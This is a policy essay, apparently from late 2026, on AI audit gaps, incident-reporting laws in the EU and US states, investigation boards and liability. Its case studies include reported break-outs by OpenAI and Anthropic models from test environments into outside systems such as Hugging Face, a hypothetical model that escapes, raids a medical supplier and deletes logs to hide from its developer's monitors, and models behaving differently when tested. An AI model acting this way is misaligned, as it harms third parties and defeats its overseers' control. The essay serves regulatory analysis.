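California's SB 53 had been in force since January. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the conduct covered. But California sets the same high threshold for a catastrophic risk as Illinois, and the known break-ins were far below it. A developer could comply by planning for a catastrophic attack while barely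 addressing smaller ones. California also had no auditor to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, observes that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, has much the same gap, although its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced it on 23 July. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only certain events, and only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during structured testing. The mismatch is probably because the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

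### The research exemption in EU law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market or into service. This exemption is reasonable because developers can't show that a model meets a standard until they have tested it, and imposing the full set of legal duties on every experiment would mostly burden small laboratories. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that other EU law still applies to the research.

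Some lawyers think the exemption means that the Act does not cover the break-ins. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) contrasts his view with that of an unnamed European Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

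The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. A model's escape involves neither, so this exclusion does not settle whether the exemption applies.

The Commission also argued, in comments to MLex (2026), that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty and that a broad reading of the exemption would require updating the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

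The exemption also fits some of the models better than others. OpenAI's internal prototype was never for sale, but the same tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from the "pre-release" model. A company will find it harder to argue that the Act's duty to assess risks does not cover its own staff's use of a model that is already on the European market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people close to the Commission reasoned similarly, saying that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment despite the exemption. By early December, the Commission had not decided whether to open formal investigations.

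An auditor would have to resolve this dispute before considering any evidence. If Scannell is right, a developer whose test environment has an open internet connection complies with the Act, and the auditor has nothing to report. If the official is right, that developer's duties may depend on whether a model finds the connection.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

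Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash. California law requires drivers who have damaged only property to stop at the nearest place where they won't block traffic. After a crash that injures somebody, drivers must stop at the scene. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The taxi therefore pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. An attentive human driver would have known something had happened and got out to look.

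To put driverless cars on California's public roads, a company had to certify to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe, and that they could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed. The department reviewed the application, but the state did not require an outside audit. Federal vehicle standards did not include a test of driving software. Cruise had its permits, so it had formally met the rules. The department suspended the permits three weeks after the crash and declared the cars unsafe for the public.

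The certification rule covered roughly the right hazard, a car that gets into trouble and must make itself safe. But the car's software had to identify the kind of trouble. An auditor could have watched a hundred taxis pull over correctly after simulated faults without learning how a taxi would respond with a person underneath it.

More driving would not have exposed the fault in time. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company needs 30 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 10 million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about five million miles. A staged test in which a taxi ran over a dummy and the dummy stayed underneath would have been much cheaper, but it required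 someone to anticipate that scenario.

Cruise's conduct afterwards was a separate failure. Its staff met regulators the next day and showed them a video. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw the footage only up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the department, but that nobody mentioned it there. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had meant to mislead. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay that agency $1.5 million. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and paid a further $500,000.

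An auditor who compared the written reports with the full video would have found the omission in minutes, because the duty to report the crash was clear. Finding it would not have prevented any of the woman's injuries, but regulators would have learned sooner that taxis still on the road had the same fault. The omission also makes Cruise's earlier paperwork less reliable as evidence, because a company that leaves the worst part out of a crash report may also have left things out of its permit applications. The investigations into the crash did not establish that Cruise had done so.

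### Hiring software and age

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves age out of its bias audits. The city took its categories, sex and race or ethnicity, from a form that American employers already use to report their workforce to the federal government, and the form does not include age. Federal law has banned age discrimination in employment since 1967, so the city can't have left age out because it failed to foresee the problem.

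Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools for screening job applicants discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The age claim is now the most advanced part of this large lawsuit. Part of the case concerns disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to.

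No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the federal court in northern California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. The judge later also let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If the court breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually.

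Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them. If customers do use the tool differently, an auditor can learn less from the vendor's combined figures. Suppose two employers use the same tool on equal numbers of older and younger applicants. At the first, the tool selects half of each group, while at the second it selects half of the younger applicants but only 20% of the older ones. Across both employers, the selection rate for older applicants is 35%, and the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. At the second employer alone, the ratio is 0.40.

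Workday announced in 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The proposed classes cover six years of job applications, so many of the rejections came before the certificate. In any case, the certifier would not have had to calculate how often a given employer's settings rejected people over 40.

Adding age to the bias audit would be a simple change to the rule, but harder to carry out. Many employers avoid asking applicants their age, because a rejected applicant could use the question as evidence of discrimination. An auditor would have to estimate ages from graduation dates or work histories. These are often incomplete, and older applicants sometimes leave them out on purpose.

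### Recalls of AI medical devices

The broadest figures on how common such failures are come from medical devices, where a regulator checks each product before sale and keeps a public record of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the American market by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls.

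Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 recalls, more than any other problem. Another 44 recalls involved devices that worked too slowly or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's decision, roughly twice the share for all devices that reach the market by the usual route. Companies using that route, including makers of pulse oximeters, must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, but often need not test it on patients first. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record.

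Lee and colleagues suspect that the missing validation let faults through. The timing of the recalls supports them, because a trial with patients might have caught faults that show up in the first months of ordinary use. But AI devices are newer than most. A device cleared in 2024 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year, so the recalls may cluster early partly because the products are new.

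The link between skipped validation and recalls has other possible explanations. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may rush products to market to please investors. They may also sell many more units, so their customers would find more faults even if the devices were equally good. If large companies were also the ones that skipped validation, the effects of company size and skipped validation would be hard to separate with only 60 recalled devices.

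Recall rates are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall software over a fault that harmed nobody and correct it with an update, while a device that misses tumours may stay on sale because nobody has noticed. The recall rate therefore depends partly on how well hospitals and manufacturers look for faults. A 6% rate could mean that the other 94% of devices are sound, or that nobody has yet checked many of them closely in use.

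Even so, the study is directly relevant to what a pass means, because an outside body had checked every device. A stricter reviewer using the same equivalence test would have passed most of them, since the test didn't assess whether a device helped patients. Requiring clinical validation before sale would probably have caught some of the 109 errors of diagnosis or measurement. It would have done less to prevent devices from failing after years of service, and it would have delayed the other 890 devices, some of which presumably benefit patients.

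### Better audits or different rules

The table sorts the cases by the gap that allowed the harm. The last two columns are judgements, and the judgement on Workday assumes the applicants' claims are true.

| Case | Kind of gap | Would a better audit under the same rule have helped? | What change of rule might have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | Known hazard with no release test | Only if the auditor had tested the model against the Model Spec | A sycophancy test that can block a launch |
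| Anthropic's break-ins | Isolation that the company assumed and did not verify | Yes, if the audit covered test environments | A connection check before each test |
| OpenAI's break-ins | Safeguards tied to release, or to an ability not yet measured | Partly, by exposing alerts that nobody acted on | Monitoring of internal tests |
| Cruise's dragging | Hazard named, but with a poor test | Probably not | Staged tests of what the car does after hitting a person |
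| Cruise's crash reports | None, because the rule required a full report | Yes | None needed |
| Workday's screening tools | Age left out of the audit | No | Adding age to the bias audit |
| Recalled medical devices | Clearance without clinical testing | For few of them | Clinical validation before sale |

Better audits would have helped most where auditors could check a simple fact, such as whether a machine was online or whether a report matched a video. They would have helped less where the rule tested for the wrong thing, because the system would usually still have passed, only with better documentation.

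Each of these harms was arguably foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the update, people had worried for decades about AI systems escaping control, and traffic law already distinguished between damaging property and injuring a pedestrian. This judgment may partly be hindsight, since a harm is easier to explain once its cause is known. But the cases suggest that drafters could do a lot by collecting the concerns that testers and researchers have already raised, or that related laws already reflect, before trying to imagine entirely new hazards.

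Adding a test to the rules takes time and money, and a test written after one harm may catch only that harm. OpenAI's sycophancy test would catch a model that praises every bad idea, but a model could pass it by disagreeing with users politely and still keep them talking late into the night.

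## Reviewing harm after it happens

Drafters can add a missing test to a standard only after somebody notices the harm and works out what caused it. Ex post review takes place once a system is in use or has already hurt people. Reviewers examine what happened, whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the standard should change.

Reviewing harm after release has five parts, and each can reveal something that no auditor could have known beforehand. In the example of the invented developer's lonely users, somebody first has to detect the harm, perhaps a researcher who notices that heavy users have stopped seeing their friends. The developer then reports it to an authority, which may have heard the same from two other companies, a pattern that an auditor inside one company could not see. Investigators look for the cause and might find a training change that rewarded long conversations.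 An auditor could have confirmed that staff approved the change, but had no reason to single it out. Next, the authority orders a remedy and learns whether it works on real users. Finally, the drafters revise the standard so that the next auditor can check for this harm.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Diffuse harms are much harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery, which users spotted within days. If a chatbot with 10 million regular users raised the share who become severely isolated in a year from 2% to 2.2%, 20,000 more people would become isolated, but they would look just like the 200,000 who would have become isolated anyway. Researchers would have to follow about 80,000 users and 80,000 similar non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

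The developer could do this fairly easily by giving the model to some users a few months before the others and comparing the two groups. Outsiders mostly can't, because the company holds the usage records. But the company has little incentive to look for a harm that it would then have to fix. A regulator can sometimes compel a company to answer questions. The FTC can do so without accusing the company of anything, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they monitored harm to children.

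Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan, then actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The plan forms part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can check that it exists and that staff follow it. But the stated aim of the monitoring is to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and a provider that collects only the data needed for this could miss a harm that the requirements don't mention. Article 72 would also probably not have helped the lonely users, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

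### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
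- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule matters more for AI than for most products because a developer's natural response to a fault is to replace the model within hours. Keeping a copy of the faulty model, its settings and its logs would let the developer protect users quickly without destroying the evidence.

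Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if the breach injures nobody.

### When a compliant system is still dangerous

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. A national authority that finds such a system must require the company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system on the EU market. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

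Suppose a hiring tool has passed its conformity assessment, but an authority discovers that it rejects most applicants over 50 at certain employers. The authority can order a correction without finding that the provider broke a rule. Companies can reasonably object that this makes compliance less predictable, since they may follow every rule and still have to change the product. But the order applies only to future conduct, the Commission reviews it, and the EU's model rules for product laws have contained a similar provision since 2008.

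The power covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027. An authority can also act only on a risk it has found. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand safeguards or restrict a model's sale if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

A remedy can also come too late. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and no order can reverse a death. With a hazard like an engineered pandemic, the first case could do too much harm for regulators to wait and learn from it. They have to rely on tests before release and on reports of smaller events that might have become disasters.

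### Incident reports in three American states

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Their laws define these incidents in nearly the same way because legislators borrowed from one another. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (DWT, 2026), a law firm's summary. The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois then modelled its law on the other two, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

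| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
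| First yearly summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California business groups objected to the 15-day limit because a company may not know all the facts by then, according to *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis prepared for legislators. The Illinois General Assembly's 72-hour limit gives companies less time to learn the facts, but the report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description, and the developer may amend it later. A company with reasonable grounds to think an incident happened can usually write that much in an afternoon.

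Every frontier developer must report, whatever its revenue. But the Illinois penalty clause for failing to report lists only *large* frontier developers, so a smaller company that did not report would apparently face no fine under that clause.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose the invented developer tests how well a new model can attack computers. The model escapes the test environment, breaks into a medical supplier's server and copies 300 customer records. Nobody is injured, and the supplier spends $200,000 on repairs. Does the developer have to report this to Illinois?

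Illinois requires developers to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It encourages them to report incidents with smaller models. California uses the same threshold, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to have crossed it. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models stayed below it.

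If the model is large enough, the event must fit at least one of four clauses:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The model entered the supplier's server, but nobody touched the model's own weights. Even if it had copied itself to that server, there was no injury.
2. Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the damage is far below the Act's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in losses. A lawyer might argue that a small attack is a catastrophic risk partly coming true. The more natural reading is that the very large harm itself has to happen.
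3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. The developer arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

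Only the fourth clause can apply without a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and whether it does depends on how the model escaped. If the model used an open internet connection, it deceived nobody. Logging in to the supplier's server with a stolen password would deceive the supplier, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. Exploiting an unknown software flaw to get out, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face break-in, defeats a control but isn't obviously deceptive. Deleting log entries to hide activity from the developer's monitors would probably count as deception under the clause.

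The developer would have a weak defence if it said that the deception happened during an evaluation, because it designed the test to elicit hacking, not to see whether the model would deceive its monitors. But it can still argue that the deletion did not demonstrate a *materially* increased catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't explain how to measure a material increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether there was one.

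On the basic facts, the developer does not have to report the break-in. The same would be true in California and New York. The supplier may have to warn its customers under data breach laws. It could also use Illinois's public reporting channel, but officials there are only required to review developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The state's annual audit would not help either, because it covers only the section on frameworks and disclosures.

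### What earlier drafts would have caught

Legislators in California and New York considered broader definitions. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft in which loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property". The supplier's $200,000 bill would probably have met that definition. The draft would also have required developers to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, and deception by a model even if it did not demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk.

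By September the sponsors had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists a change that made some kinds of incident count only if they "actually result in harm", so the sponsors left out near misses deliberately.

New York's original bill, the State Assembly's *A. 6453*, used a broader definition of "safety incident". It included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the critical failure of a technical or administrative control. The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model that broke out of a test and into a medical supplier would have had a good chance of qualifying. The National Law Review's account of the RAISE Act's reporting duty includes failed controls and unauthorised use, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026)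 replaced that wording with the narrower definition.

There is a case for the narrower definition of a reportable incident. Every day, AI agents do things nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file, and thousands of trivial reports could bury a serious one. California legislative staff expected that handling reports and related work might cost the state a few million dollars a year even under the narrow definition. Every report also describes a weakness that a thief could exploit.

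But a state that hears only about injuries will learn slowly. Suppose one break-in in 200 injures somebody. The chance that the first 50 injure nobody is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so officials would most likely hear nothing while the same fault recurred 50 times. Aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots and controllers report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the people responsible report them promptly. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, nearly all about flights that landed safely.

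Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The choices they identify include whether to count near misses and whether to combine compulsory reports with voluntary ones. A state could keep its narrow definition of what companies must report and add a confidential channel for voluntary reports of near misses, with some protection for companies that use it. The companies that volunteer reports would probably be the more careful developers, so the reports would not show how common near misses are, but they would still show how the failures happen.

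New York may be able to improve matters without a new law. DWT points out that its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The department probably could not drop the injury requirement, but it could specify what demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" so that the fourth clause covers more escapes. This assumes that the state laws survive, and DWT thinks the federal government, which wants a single light national standard, might challenge them.

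The states will share little of what is reported to them. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. In all three states, developers' incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the yearly summaries contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove almost every detail to hide which company was involved. An engineer at another company who read a summary mentioning two losses of control would learn very little about how to prevent a third. Ziosi and co-authors expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and want California to make sure that developers report enough information about them.

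### An investigation board

Several researchers have proposed an AI counterpart to the NTSB, the American agency that investigated the assumptions behind the 737 MAX. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in 2017. The NTSB has its own investigators and can demand documents and testimony. It draws on the manufacturer's engineers for technical knowledge but keeps out lawyers and insurers. It then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes.

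The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't fine anyone or rewrite a rule, and American law bars people who sue for damages from using its conclusions as evidence. Witnesses therefore have less to lose by explaining what they did. Other agencies can still seek to punish the company. While the NTSB examined how long pilots take to react, the Justice Department investigated whether Boeing had deceived regulators. The NTSB published its recommendations on those reaction times about six months after the second 737 MAX crash, without waiting for the final accident reports.

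The United States briefly had a similar body for computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in early 2022. Its members came from government and industry, and most had other jobs. In 2024 the board published a report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, concluding that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The board was able to criticise a powerful company without the power to compel evidence, but it depended on Microsoft's cooperation and had no statute to protect it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was still investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

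An AI board would therefore need a permanent staff, a legal right to evidence and a founding statute. It would also need companies to keep the right records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators could be unable to determine the cause of a failure.

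With those records, AI investigators could rerun the accident, which air crash investigators can't do. Suppose they put the saved model back into a sealed copy of the test 1,000 times, and it breaks into the supplier's server in 60 of them. They then repeat the runs with an added line warning that some of the computers may be real, and it breaks in only twice. The missing warning was evidently a large part of the cause. This method fails if the model recognises the replay, which is a real concern because models already adjust their behaviour to who seems to be testing them.

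Hindsight can mislead even a well-equipped board. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. The testers' remark before the GPT-4o update that the model "felt" slightly off now looks like a clear warning, but a sensible manager would learn to discount such remarks if testers made them before three launches in four and nearly all of those launches went well. Investigators should ask how often the same warning came before launches that caused no trouble. They could also mix the pre-launch file with files from uneventful launches and see whether any of a few outside experts picks it out.

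A board for frontier AI would also have fewer cases to learn from than the NTSB. NTSB investigators build their skills on more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, while a board that took only critical safety incidents, as the states define them, might wait years for its first case. It would have to investigate near misses to have enough work.

### The American and European inquiries

For now, regulators whose main job is not overseeing AI do most of the reviewing. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*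 (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can compel evidence, which the Cyber Safety Review Board could not. It can act against unfair practices, which are those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test could cover a harm that no AI standard mentions. It fits the harm to lonely users fairly well, but fits the break-ins less well because their victims were mostly organisations. The FTC can also act if a company's statements about its safeguards misled consumers.

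The disadvantage is that the FTC is looking for violations, so a company facing a subpoena will have its lawyers check every answer, and engineers may be less willing to speculate about what went wrong. The FTC also publishes little until it brings or settles a case, so other developers may wait years to learn anything from the investigation.

The inquiry could still lead to a new written standard. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook required both the privacy programme and the assessments that PwC carried out. If the FTC reached a similar settlement with an AI developer, an auditor could check whether the company followed the terms, and the drafters could stop the company from choosing its own criteria.

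Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, but the Commission had not announced a decision. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Part of the delay may come from the dispute over whether the Act covers testing at all, which an accident investigator would not have had to settle before asking for the logs.

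### Keeping the standard up to date

The lessons of an investigation have to reach the people who write the standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that a fixed AI standard soon becomes inadequate, and may do harm by adding to an inconsistent set of rules. Drafters write it before the systems exist, larger models develop abilities that nobody forecast, and users find new ways of working with them. Other technology also changes, so a model that is no help to a bioterrorist today may become dangerous when somebody releases better protein-design software. Early language models only produced text, so auditors had no reason to test whether they could carry out a project. In 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to pursue multi-step plans.

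Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising the methods auditors use. Their models include the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which issues guidance when American accountants are unsure how to treat a new kind of transaction. The AI board would rely mainly on principles, supported by adaptable rules. They distrust fixed numerical limits because they expect companies that find compliance expensive to move as close to the limit as they can.

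They also want auditors to report a serious fault even if the company fixed it during the audit, just as a financial auditor reports a false statement that the client has since corrected. And they want auditors to be suspicious of a company with no record of internal safety failures, since any developer that looks properly will find some. For example, if the invented developer's incident log is empty after a year of testing dangerous models, its auditor could already conclude that the company most likely wasn't recording incidents.

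A permanent board could also base its rules on several accidents instead of only the latest one. A rule based only on Anthropic's break-ins might have required a connection check before each test, which would not have stopped OpenAI's. A board that compared the two cases would be more likely to require live monitoring of every such test. But waiting for several cases would leave the first fault uncorrected, so the board could issue the narrow rule at once with an expiry date, then replace it once it has compared more cases.

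A board can still be slow to act. The 2008 financial crisis exposed how late American banks recorded losses on bad loans, but FASB did not issue its new rule until 2016, and the largest banks began to apply it in 2020. Manheim and colleagues concede that companies could capture an AI board, and they leave its funding, structure and powers for developers, auditors and regulators to negotiate. The board might only publish standards, or it might also accredit auditors and collect their results. If developers paid for it voluntarily, it could be reluctant to offend them, just as auditors are reluctant to offend clients, so a compulsory levy would be safer. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws.

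The board would also need to know what had gone wrong. Illinois officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that list does not include a private standards board. The states have some ways to revise their own rules. Illinois and New York will include any recommended changes to their Acts in the yearly summaries. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its remit does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

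## Liability after harm, and whether compliance should be a defence

In a negligence case, a court can judge a developer's conduct before anyone revises the standard, even if no rule described that conduct. The court asks whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen. Suppose one of the invented developer's lonely users falls into a severe depression and sues. The framework covered only weapons and the audit found no violations, but a jury could still decide that a careful company would have read its users' complaints and changed the model.

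Such claims have begun to reach the courts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

California also bars developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still lets developers argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

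### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits after harm or regulation beforehand will control a risk better.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A developer usually knows its models better than any regulator, which favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. But a government may know more about how terrorists work, and it can compare reports from several companies.

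Another factor is whether the company could pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in assets runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $2 million a year on removing the risk, although spending up to $100 million would be worthwhile for society. This favours regulation, including for the largest developers, who couldn't pay for a disaster like an engineered pandemic either.

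Companies may also escape liability. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million users, 200,000 people would have become isolated anyway, and the chatbot isolated another 20,000. The chance that the chatbot caused any one of these 220,000 people's isolation is only about 9%. A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so without further evidence they would all lose.

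The last factor is administrative cost. Liability costs little until somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to pay to check harmless developers as well. But lawsuits are expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in American injury cases, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. There are few frontier developers to audit, and at $1 million each, yearly audits of ten companies could cost less than the legal fees in one very large lawsuit.

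For AI, then, the factors point in different directions. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), showed that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better. A regulator can set a minimum that suits a typical company, and the threat of lawsuits gives an unusually dangerous company a reason to do more. If meeting the minimum were a complete defence, that company could meet it and do nothing more.

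### Deciding before or after the act

Lawmakers also have to choose when to work out what the law requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, from standards, whose content a court supplies afterwards. (In this sense a "standard" is an open-ended duty such as "take reasonable care", and not a detailed text like ISO/IEC 42001.)

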